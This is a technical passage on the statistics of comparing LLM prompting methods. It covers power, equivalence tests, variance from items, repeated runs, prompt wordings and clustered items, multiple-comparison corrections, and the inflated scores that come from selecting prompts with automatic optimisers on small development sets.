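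Someone who has only a sample-size calculator for separate samples can multiply its answer by 1 minus the correlation between the two methods' results, but Kotawala also warns that this works only if the calculator's formula includes the variances of both methods. If it includes only one, the result is about half of what it should be. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut would then give 515 paired items instead of the correct 1,028. A study with 515 items would have about 51% power instead of 80%.

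Kotawala lists three sources that lead to this mistake: a textbook formula by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, the free program G*Power, and the pwr package for the statistics language R. The claim about R doesn't match the package's output. In an example from UVA StatLab's *2 Proportion tests*, the package gives 567 items per group, while a formula with only one variance would have given 284. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains that G*Power has a procedure for McNemar's test, so its users don't need the shortcut. They enter the share of discordant items and the ratio between the two kinds, which are 0.20 and 14/6 in the running example. Kotawala doesn't claim that anyone has made the mistake in published work on language models.

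### Weak tests exaggerate the differences they find

Low power also distorts significant results. Suppose again that A is truly 8 points better than B, the methods disagree on 20% of items, and the sample has 100 items. The standard error is 4.4 points, so a gap must exceed about 8.6 points to be significant. Every significant result in A's favour therefore overstates the true difference. Significant gaps average 11.9 points, about one and a half times the true difference.

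The table repeats this calculation for other true differences, using the normal approximation.

| True difference | Power | Average size of a significant gap | Significant results that favour the wrong method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 10.7 points | 11% |
| 4 points | 15% | 11.0 points | 1.5% |
| 8 points | 44% | 11.9 points | under 0.1% |
| 12 points | 80% | 13.5 points | almost none |

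So a significant gap of 11 points on 100 items could easily come from a true difference of 4 points. If researchers publish mainly their significant results, the literature will be full of gaps of 10 points or more, even if most true differences are small.

Card and colleagues work through a similar case with 500 items, a true difference of 2 points and 10% disagreement. They estimate the power at about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the difference by an average factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80% and the factor falls to 1.1.

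Card and colleagues also collected published accuracy comparisons from 14 papers that used GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, and estimated the smallest difference each test set could detect. On the three smallest sets, the average claimed improvement was below that minimum. WNLI, one of the three, had 147 items and a minimum detectable difference of 5.3 points, but the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points. The researchers estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements came from comparisons with adequate power. This figure is rough because they had to predict most of the disagreement rates from a small set of models.

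*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) shows the same problem with 200 items. It tests methods for choosing the evidence, usually eight frames, that a model sees before it answers a multiple-choice question about a long video. The simplest method spaces the frames evenly. Lin first compared methods on 200 questions and later on the full set of 900, with the same model and marking. Three of the four differences between methods were 1.6 to 3.8 times as large on the 200 questions as on all 900. The fourth changed direction, from −3.0 points on the 200 questions to +0.6 on all 900.

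Chance may not be the only cause, because Lin had developed the methods on those 200 questions. To isolate the effect of sampling, Lin drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 from the 900 questions and compared evenly spaced frames with frames chosen by a more elaborate method. The elaborate method was 1.2 points better on the full set but worse in 35.8% of the subsets, and the middle 95% of the differences spanned 10.5 points. Samples of new questions would vary more, since each subset contained over a fifth of the full set.

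This was predictable from the formula. The two methods disagreed on 37 of the original 200 questions (18.5%), which gives a minimum detectable difference of 8.4 points. Lin reports 8.5, using a slightly simpler formula. According to Lin, papers in this field typically claim gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions.

### When "not significant" means "about equal"

A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equally good, and we can use a power calculation to measure how weakly it supports equality. With 100 items and 20% disagreement, the paired test would give a non-significant result about 95% of the time if A and B were equal, and about 56% of the time if A were truly 8 points better. A non-significant result is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely if the methods are equal as if A is 8 points better.

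To show that two methods are about equal, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses an equivalence margin, m, which is the largest difference too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in one direction or the other. The evaluator runs a one-sided test at the 5% level for each direction and declares equivalence only if both are significant. With the textbook method, both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% risk at one end.

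Lin ran this test on the full set of 900 questions. The 90% interval for the elaborate method's advantage was −1.2 to +3.7 points, so the methods were equivalent within 5 points but not within 3. Lin acknowledges that the 5-point margin is a choice, based on the largest gain that papers in the field usually claim. The result rules out a gain of 5 points but not a gain of 2 or 3 points, which many researchers would be glad to publish.

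Equivalence tests need large samples. If the two methods are truly equal, the number of paired items for 80% power is

N = (1.645 + 1.282)² · r/m² = 8.56 · r/m²

The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5% level. The 1.282 replaces 0.84 because the 20% risk of failure is divided between the two ends of the margin. When the two methods disagree on 20% of items, a margin of 5 points requires about 690 items and a margin of 3 points about 1,900. On 100 items, the 90% interval extends about 7.4 points to each side of the observed difference, so it can't fit inside a 5-point margin even if the two methods get identical scores.

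Some decisions need only a single one-sided test. In the earlier cost example, long reasoning was about 175 times as expensive as answering directly, so a team might pay for it only if it adds at least 5 points. To justify answering directly, the team has to show that the gain is below 5 points, and it doesn't have to rule out that reasoning makes the answers worse. If the methods are truly equal, about 500 items give this test 80% power.

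An evaluator who can't run either test can still report how small a difference the study could detect. In their protocol, Alseelawi and Aljumaily require every finding of "no evidence of an effect" to be reported with the smallest effect the design could have detected. For 100 items and 20% disagreement, the evaluator would report that the study found no significant difference and had 80% power only for differences of 12 points or more. The interval for the paired difference should appear next to this statement.

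## What variation does a binomial interval leave out?

Method B's 95% Wilson interval, 60.4% to 78.1%, comes from 100 items, one prompt text and one answer per item. It allows for all variation that arises by chance separately for each item, including which items entered the sample and, because models usually pick their tokens partly at random, which answer the model gave. Hardware effects like those in the study by Kübler and colleagues behave in much the same way.

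The interval leaves out variation from choices that affect all the items at once, such as the wording of the prompt, the worked examples in it, and the program that extracts and grades the answers. It also assumes that the items are independent.

### Variance between and within items

Suppose the model would answer item i correctly with probability pᵢ if it attempted the item many times. The average of these probabilities is the accuracy p. The variance of a single result then has two parts:

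p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part is the between-item variance, which is large when some items are much harder than others. The second is the within-item variance, which is large when the model often changes its result on the same item. If an evaluator runs each of n items R times and averages the results, the standard error is

SE = √((between + within/R)/n)

Repeated runs reduce only the within-item part of an estimate's variance, while new items reduce both the within-item and between-item parts. For example, method B's variance of 0.21 (0.70 × 0.30) could consist of 0.15 between items and 0.06 within items.

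| Items | Runs per item | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 4.1 points |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.3 points |

Even unlimited runs of the same 100 items would leave a standard error of 3.9 points. With n items run R times each and a fixed number of calls C = nR, the variance is (R × between-item variance + within-item variance)/C, which is smallest when R is 1. An evaluator should therefore run each item once, as long as unused items are available for free.

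These variances are close to measured ones. On the 99 programming problems that Zhou and colleagues used, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. In the example above, the figure is 15%. Miller gives an illustration in which repeats help much more. He assumes that the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the within-item variance twice the between-item variance, so unlimited repeats cut the total by two thirds. Zhou and colleagues' real problems mostly gave the same result on every run, which left little for repeats to average out. They used a temperature of 0.3, however, and repeats would probably help more at higher settings. (Temperature is the decoding setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens.)

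Lowering the temperature doesn't by itself make a score more precise. Suppose Miller's evenly spread items are true/false questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives the answer it finds more likely, so it gets the same half of the items right every time and the other half wrong. The within-item variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the between-item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays at 1/4. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observed nearly the same thing when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what code does. When the temperature fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the main source of variance shifted from the runs to the items, but the total hardly changed.

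If the developer reveals token probabilities, a better option for answer-only prompts is to score each item by the probability the model gives to the right answer, instead of by 0 or 1. This removes the within-item variance with one call per item. It doesn't work for chain-of-thought prompting, where the answer depends on the reasoning the model happens to write first.

### Measured effects of repeated runs

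Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems. They wrote the prompts in English and Spanish, with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, and set the temperature to 0.7. Models in the GPT-4 family changed their answers between runs on about 35% of the problems, and Grok-4 did so on about 10%.

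Ten of the 12 single-run rankings differed from the combined three-run ranking in the order of at least one pair of models. The researchers therefore recommend at least two runs. But the combined ranking comes from the same 105 problems and includes the run it is compared with, so it can't be treated as the true order. A ranking that stays the same across three runs could still change with new problems. The significance tests gave the same results with one run as with three, because the differences being tested were large.

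According to the paper, averaging three runs lowered the typical standard error by only 5%, from 2.88 to 2.73 points. The paper also says that the error falls roughly with the square root of the number of runs, which would have lowered it to 1.7 points, so it isn't clear what the 5% measures. The correlation between runs of the same problem is more useful. It averaged 0.68, meaning that about 68% of the variance was between problems. At that correlation, three runs would narrow an interval for new problems by about 11%, while three times as many problems would narrow it by 42%.

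*Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) ran each configuration ten times on 100 items and took the majority answer. The majority vote beat a single run in 6 of 32 configurations on one task and 8 of 32 on another, and the average gain was below 0.3 points, so the main study used single runs. However, a majority vote changes the method being tested, as self-consistency does. Averaging the ten scores would have given a more precise estimate of the original method's accuracy, and the vote results don't show how much more precise.

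### Repeats in a paired comparison

Repeated runs of each item help more when two methods answer the same items, because pairing cancels much of the variance between items but none of the variance between runs of the same item. Chance affects each method's answer separately.

Suppose A and B disagree on 20% of items and their paired difference has a variance of 0.194 per item. If each method has a within-item variance of 0.06, variation between runs accounts for 0.12 of this total and variation between items for the other 0.074. Running 100 items four times each instead of once would lower the standard error of the difference from 4.4 to 3.2 points. That is a 27% reduction, compared with 11% for B's score alone. Running 400 items once each would lower the standard error of the difference further, to 2.2 points.

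Wang, a researcher at Meta, compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that variation between runs usually contributed more to the standard error of the paired difference than variation between items did. On MATH500, a 500-item version of MATH, it typically contributed more than twice as much. On HumanEval's 164 problems, a typical pair of models would need to differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant with one run each, but only by 2 to 4 points after averaging many runs.

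These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues because that study measured the error in single scores rather than in the difference between two. They also don't overturn the rule about new items. With MATH500's ratio of two to one, four runs per item would reduce the paired standard error by 37%, while four times as many items would reduce it by 50%. Wang mostly compared different models, so the results may not hold for two prompting methods on one model.

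### When repeats are worth buying

Suppose an evaluator has run all 164 HumanEval problems once and has no more items to add. If the within-item variance is 0.06, the standard error for accuracy on those problems is √(0.06/164), or 1.9 points. Running each problem four times halves this error, but it reduces the standard error for generalized accuracy, which extends to similar problems outside the benchmark, only from 3.6 to 3.2 points.

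Repeats can also pay when new items are expensive. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs as

R* = √((within/between) × (cost of a new item/cost of a call))

With an overall ratio of 0.28, the best number of runs per item reaches 1 when an item costs as much as about 3.5 calls. Because runs come in whole numbers, a second run is better than more items only when an item costs at least as much as 7 calls, or about $3 at 43.84 cents per long answer. Five runs are best when an item costs as much as around 88 calls, or $39. A team could easily spend that much if it pays experts to write and check new problems, but another item sampled from a published benchmark is free.

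Finally, the evaluator may want to know how reliable a method is. A method that always solves the same 70% of items gets the same average score as one that solves every item 70% of the time, but users would experience them very differently. In a real example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their results on individual questions were more consistent for word problems about tables than for questions about logical fallacies. Only repeated runs can show such a difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three runs per item, which also gives a rough estimate of the two variances.

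An evaluator who repeats runs shouldn't count them as extra items. They should compute the standard error from each item's average result, or use the method for grouped items described below.

### Items that come in groups

Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Such questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of items in the same group:

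SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) · Σ(xᵢ − p̂)(xⱼ − p̂))

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the results for two different items in one group, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Plain SE | Clustered SE |
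|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The design effect is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. For groups of m items, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of unrelated items that would be equally informative. For DROP, the design effect is (1.34/0.44)², or about 9.3, so its 9,622 questions are worth only about 1,030. Repeated runs are also a group. Zhou and colleagues' median correlation between runs was 0.744, so five runs have a design effect of about 4. That is why the interval from pooled runs was half as wide as it should have been for new problems.

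A small uniform sample largely avoids this problem. If an evaluator draws 100 individual questions from DROP, few of them share a passage, so the design effect is only about 1.09 and the plain formula gives a standard error about 4% too small. If the evaluator instead draws six whole passages, with about 100 questions in all, the actual standard error is about three times as large as the formula gives.

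Clustered standard errors need many groups to be accurate. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped items, giving each group its own accuracy. In small samples, neither the plain nor the clustered textbook interval had the stated coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had it at every sample size. The simulation favoured that model because it drew its data from the same distributions the model assumed. The simulated grouping was also strong, with a correlation above 0.5 in about 63% of cases. Grouping in DROP is similarly strong, but in RACE-H it is much weaker.

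A paired comparison is affected by the correlation between differences within a group, because one method may be better only on certain groups. Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as groups and repeated the power analysis for neighbouring models on the leaderboard. The number of unresolved pairs rose from 4 to 6 out of 9. The models in fourth and fifth place differed by 6.6 points, which would take 432 items to detect if the items were independent. But the gap came mainly from a few subjects, and correcting for the grouping raised the requirement to 13,621 items, more than the benchmark has.

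The result depends on how the groups are defined. Splitting each subject in half left 5 pairs unresolved, and grouping by difficulty left all 9 unresolved, although Kotawala measured difficulty from the same models' results. Random groups left the original 4, as expected. Subjects may not need the correction at all, because all 14 are in the benchmark and a claim about only those subjects has no uncertainty from which ones were chosen. The correction is for claims that extend to other subjects. In a sample of 100 items, with about 7 per subject, even the fourth and fifth models would have a design effect of only 1.2.

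### One prompt text or a prompting method?

A binomial interval is suitable for a company that plans to use one particular prompt, because the company only needs to know how well that prompt works. The claim "chain-of-thought prompting beats answer-only prompting" is broader because it covers many possible prompts. The evaluator has tested one of them, and another might have scored higher or lower on every sample.

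Let w be the standard deviation of accuracy across reasonable wordings, and suppose the evaluator divides the items among m wordings chosen at random. The standard error for the method is then approximately

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n + w²/m)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that w is 3 points and accuracy is 70%.

| Items | Binomial SE | SE for the method, one wording | SE for the method, ten wordings |
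|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 5.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 3.3 points | 1.7 points |

With only one wording, the standard error cannot fall below 3 points, however many items are tested. Dividing the items among ten wordings, as Santana Junior and colleagues did, requires no extra calls. When two methods are compared, the wording of each adds error. If A and B each use one wording, the paired standard error rises from 4.4 to 6.1 points, so the 8-point gap is only 1.3 standard errors instead of 1.8.

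The size of w varies, and the evaluator has to measure it. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models with reworded prompts that kept the same meaning. They found substantial sensitivity to wording even in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. Their method estimates how many rewordings an evaluator needs for a meaningful result. By the formula above, if w is 3 points, an evaluator would need nine wordings to reduce that part of the error to 1 point.

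Versions of what seems to be the same method can differ by much more than 3 points, as the requested and forced direct answers did in the study by Ariel and colleagues. Worked examples also affect scores. In the peer-review study, Llama 3.3 70B scored 28%, 33% and 39% on one 100-item task with three ways of supplying examples, and 31% without any, though some of that spread may be due to the small sample.

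Other studies found little effect but could have missed a moderate one. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues got the best statistical fit when they left out whether the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Zhou and colleagues compared a detailed prompt with a minimal one but acknowledged that 99 problems were too few to detect effects smaller than about 5 points.

Testing every wording on every item would be expensive. PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), needs only a small share of the combinations. In its simplest form, it gives each wording a quality θ and each item a difficulty β, and assumes that

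P(right answer) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β))

The evaluator runs a random selection of wording–item pairs, estimates θ and β from the results, and uses the formula to predict the results for the remaining pairs. Averaging over the items gives an estimated accuracy for each wording, from which the evaluator can find the median or the worst 5%. On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the spread over 100 prompt templates with as many runs as two ordinary evaluations, or 2% of the runs needed to test every pair. The simplest form assumes that a better wording helps equally on all items, so it can miss a wording that helps on some and hurts on others.

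### Errors in extracting and grading answers

A grading program usually has to find the final answer in the model's text before it can check it. Suppose it marks a share a of right answers as wrong and a share b of wrong answers as right. The expected score is then

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a and b are the same for both methods, the gap between the methods is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 5% and b = 2%, an 8-point gap becomes 7.4 points, a change that hardly matters on a small budget.

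Scoring errors that affect only one method are more serious. Suppose method A's true accuracy is 78% and method B's is 70%, but A writes long answers and the scoring program misses 5% of its correct ones and none of B's. A's measured accuracy falls to 74.1%, and the gap shrinks from 8 points to 4.1. Testing more items would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Reading some of the answers marked wrong from each method is a check that takes little effort. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues reviewed all their outputs by hand.

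Some evaluators use another language model as the grader. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, cites studies suggesting that such graders are biased towards longer outputs and outputs from models of their own family. A bias towards length could favour chain-of-thought over answer-only prompting. AISI proposes statistical models that estimate the quality of the grader and of the evaluated model together.

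### Models with random effects

A generalized linear mixed model can include several of these sources of variation at once. It describes the log-odds of a right answer as a sum of effects. The prompting method has a fixed effect, which the evaluator wants to estimate. Items and wordings have random effects, meaning that the model treats the tested ones as draws from larger populations and estimates how much those populations vary.

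*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST guide mentioned earlier, applied mixed models to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages, but the intervals were narrower. This precision depends on more assumptions about the data, and the gain may be smaller in a study of two prompting methods, which has fewer results from which to estimate each item's difficulty.

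The evaluator also has to include the right effects. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues gave each problem, and each run of a problem, its own random effect. That allows for hard problems but assumes that switching models changes the log-odds by the same amount on every problem. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises considering random slopes when a condition varies within items, as a prompting method does when both methods answer every item. A random slope lets the benefit of a method differ from item to item. With the R package lme4, the evaluator could write

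`correct ~ method + (1 + method | item) + (1 | wording)`

Other sources of variation can be large even when runs agree closely. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows this with simulated ratings of language learners' replies. Agreement across five runs was above 0.9 for every combination of prompt and model, but disagreement between models about which replies were better was the largest source of error. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations also often differ by more than binomial sampling predicts, especially when models act as agents. Adding a parameter for this extra variation greatly improved the fit on a mathematics competition and a tool-use benchmark.

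Small studies often don't have enough data to fit the full model. If two methods answer each item once, with one wording each, the four counts in the paired table contain only three independent numbers for a given sample size. Even without a wording effect, the model above has five unknowns, two for the methods' average performance and three for how items vary. The evaluator has to either collect several answers per item or use the simpler paired interval. In either case, results from one wording per method support claims about those two wordings only.

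## What changes when many methods and tasks are compared?

Suppose a team scores eight prompting methods on each of eight tasks. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on every task takes 224 tests. If all the methods were equally accurate and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, about 11 of the tests would come out significant. The highest score on each task would also tend to exceed the true accuracy of the method that got it.

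### How false positives accumulate

If m independent tests each have a 5% false-positive rate, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

The family-wise error rate is the chance that at least one test in a family is significant when there are no real differences, where the family is the set of tests behind one claim. At the 5% significance level, it is 34% for eight independent tests and 76% for 28. Comparing every pair among eight methods takes 28 tests, but these aren't independent. Each method appears in seven of them, so one lucky score shifts all seven comparisons together. For eight equally accurate methods, the normal approximation gives a family-wise error rate of 51%.

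### Bonferroni, Holm and Romano–Wolf

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 28 pairs, a p-value must be at most 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, to count as significant. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5% even when the tests depend on one another.

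Holm's method gives the same guarantee with less strict cut-offs. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cut-off. To see why this works, suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. When the evaluator reaches the first true one, at most m − m₀ tests have come before it, so its cut-off is at most 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

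In the next example, a team planned to compare four methods with method B on the same 100 items.

| Method | Right answers | Discordant items (for and against) | Mid-p | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 82 | 14 and 2 | 0.002 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| D | 80 | 13 and 3 | 0.0127 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 |
| E | 79 | 12 and 3 | 0.021 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| A | 78 | 14 and 6 | 0.078 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

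Bonferroni finds only C significantly better than B, while Holm finds C, D and E.

Shaffer's method improves on Holm's when the evaluator compares every pair. If methods A and B differ in accuracy, a third method can't match both, so some combinations of true null hypotheses are impossible. With eight methods, at most 21 null hypotheses can be true once one pair differs. After the first significant result, Shaffer's cut-off is therefore 0.05/21 for each of the next seven pairs, whereas Holm's starts at 0.05/27.

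Romano–Wolf uses the data to measure how strongly the comparisons depend on one another:

1. Divide each observed difference by its standard error.
2. Draw n items with replacement, keeping all the methods' results on each item together, and recalculate every difference.
3. Subtract the observed difference from each recalculated one, so that the results vary around zero as they would if the methods were equal. Divide by the standard error and record the largest absolute value.
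4. Repeat a few thousand times. The value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed is the cut-off.
5. Declare every comparison beyond the cut-off significant, remove those comparisons, and repeat with the rest until no more are significant.

*Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018) explains that the resampling method is less conservative than Bonferroni or Holm because it preserves the dependence between tests. The gain can be small. For eight equally accurate prompting methods with equally correlated results, the first cut-off would be about 3.03 standard errors, compared with 3.12 for Bonferroni.

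### Corrections for small samples

Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf correction for 30 or more items. He prefers Shaffer's method for smaller samples, or when any method has fewer than five right answers or fewer than five wrong ones, because resampling is unreliable in those cases. He tested the corrections on groups of 3 to 20 simulated methods and on groups of 3 or 5 real models. Power here is the chance that the truly best method differs significantly from every other method.

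| Correction | Family-wise error, simulated | Power, simulated | Family-wise error, real data | Power, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.2% | 14.3% |

These figures are for right-or-wrong items, averaged over all sample sizes. Shaffer's method had equal or higher power with fewer false positives, so they give little reason to prefer Romano–Wolf. Shaffer's method also works directly on mid-p values, which Romano–Wolf replaces. However, the real-data average includes samples of 10 to 20 items, for which Arawjo doesn't recommend Romano–Wolf.

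When several confidence intervals should all be correct together, he recommends the Šidák correction, which raises the level of each of the m intervals from 95% to 0.95^(1/m). With 28 pairs, the level is 99.8%, and each interval is about 1.6 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval.

A larger family of comparisons also requires more items. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs multiplies the required number of items by 2.11. In the 40 leaderboard comparisons described earlier, the correction raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14. For the 28 pairs among eight methods, the factor is 2.0. Detecting an 8-point difference at 20% disagreement would take about 475 items instead of 240, and with 100 items, the chance of detecting it would fall from 44% to about 10%.

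An evaluator can limit this increase in sample size by planning fewer tests. Comparing seven new methods with one baseline takes 7 tests, while comparing every pair takes 28, and the factor falls to 1.6. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), a guide for applied economists, advises correcting whenever several hypotheses relate to one theory. The set of tests to correct together therefore depends on the claim, and Kotawala fixes that set before looking at any p-values. Otherwise a researcher could run 28 tests and afterwards describe only the significant ones as planned.

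### Why the best score is too high

Corrections for multiple tests don't change the scores, so they don't remove the error in the highest score. Suppose eight methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and the evaluator scores each on a separate sample of 100 items. Each score is then roughly 70% plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4.58 points, and the method with the largest error gets the highest score.

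The probability that N independent standard normal errors all fall below x is Φ(x)ᴺ, where Φ(x) is the probability for one of them. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and its average is

m_N = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the normal density. For eight methods, m_N is 1.42, so the expected winning score is 70 + 1.42 × 4.58 = 76.5%.

Shared items reduce this bias. An easy sample raises all eight scores together, which doesn't affect which method wins and averages out over repeated samples. Only the part of the error that differs between methods matters. If the methods' results have a correlation of ρ, this part has a standard deviation of SE · √(1 − ρ). For equally accurate methods, the disagreement rate r equals 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), so

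bias of the winning score = m_N · √(r/(2n))

The table gives this bias in percentage points for methods with a true accuracy of 70% and 100 items.

| Equally accurate methods | Separate samples | Shared items, 20% disagreement | Shared items, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 5.6 |

The lowest score is too low by about the same amount. With 20% disagreement, the best and worst of eight equally accurate methods would differ by 9 points on average, so the 8-point gap between A and B would be unremarkable if they were the highest and lowest of eight.

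When the methods truly differ, the winner is more likely to be the best method, and the bias is smaller. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the reduction factor as √(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences. If half the variance is real, the 4.5-point bias falls to 3.2 points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive an equivalent formula for candidate prompts scored on the same items.

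### Automatic prompt optimisers

An automatic prompt optimiser has a language model write new versions of a prompt, scores them on a development set and keeps the best. It may try dozens of versions on very few items. In *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026) scored prompts on as little as 1% of GSM8K, or 20 questions from GPQA. Averaged over three benchmarks with small subsets, prompts from the best of their four methods for choosing the subset scored 67.8% on the test items, compared with 65.7% for random subsets. However, picking the best of four methods after seeing the test scores introduces the same upward bias.

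Hu and Tang measured the bias directly by scoring the final prompts on 600 held-out items. In one experiment, small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the program tried four rewrites and kept the best one if it beat the current prompt. When it used the same 16 items in every round, the final prompt's score on them was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

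They also tested GEPA, an optimiser that revises prompts after examining the model's mistakes. The table gives GEPA's average improvement over the starting prompt, in percentage points, with 16 development items.

| Task | Gain on the development items | Gain on 600 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (classifying questions) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (classifying bank customers' queries) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
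| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

In longer runs, GEPA collected 91 candidates and overstated its gains by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. With 91 candidates, 16 items and 20% disagreement, the formula for equally accurate methods predicts an overstatement of about 20 points, so selection could account for most of it. Hu and Tang fitted their own version of the formula to each run, but its predictions were too low where the overstatement was large. They point out that GEPA had already selected the 91 candidates on the same items.

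A small development set can still lead to a good prompt. GEPA's held-out gains did not grow with the number of development items, perhaps because scoring candidates on fewer items left more of the budget for trying others. But another optimiser, MIPROv2, gained 11.4 points on TREC with 256 items and only 5.8 with 16. In the self-rewriting experiment, requiring a significant McNemar test before accepting a rewrite lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on TREC, because most useful changes were too small for the test to detect.

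Other studies also found larger gains on the items used to optimise or choose a prompt than on new items. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, optimised prompts on development sets of 14 to 32 items. In the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on those items and 5.2 on test items. Accuracy on the test examples was 95.3% when they deliberately gave the optimiser those examples as feedback, and 73.4% when they did not. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a smaller gain on 500 held-out tasks than on the 24 used to choose the prompt, and attributes the difference to selection on a small sample with a noisy grader.

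A development set can also hide differences between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts both scored 16 out of 24 but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out items. *MAGE* (2026) reports a much larger failure, in which prompts that GEPA optimised on 30 examples scored 34.0% on test items, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. The paper attributes this to overfitting, but selection noise on 30 items would rarely make a prompt look better than one that is truly 28 points more accurate, so something else probably contributed.

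### Choose on one sample, report on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the method on one sample and score it on fresh items. Because the choice is made before the fresh items are scored, the ordinary intervals and tests apply without correction. The evaluator should also run the baseline on the fresh items so that the comparison is paired. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) follows this plan for its optimised prompts, using 50 to 150 examples to choose among them and a separate test set for the final score.

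Suppose a team can afford 1,000 calls to compare seven new methods with a baseline. If it runs all eight on the same 125 items and corrects for seven tests, it can detect a difference as small as 13.5 points at 20% disagreement. If it instead runs all eight on 75 items and then only the best new method and the baseline on 200 fresh ones, the second stage can detect a difference as small as 8.7 points. The drawback is that the team is less likely to pick the best method with 75 items than with 125.

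Even a small fresh sample removes the bias. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final prompts of their self-rewriting loops on 64 unused items, the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This scoring took a tenth as many calls as a loop with 16 development items. The remaining error is ordinary sampling error and can be larger than the gain.

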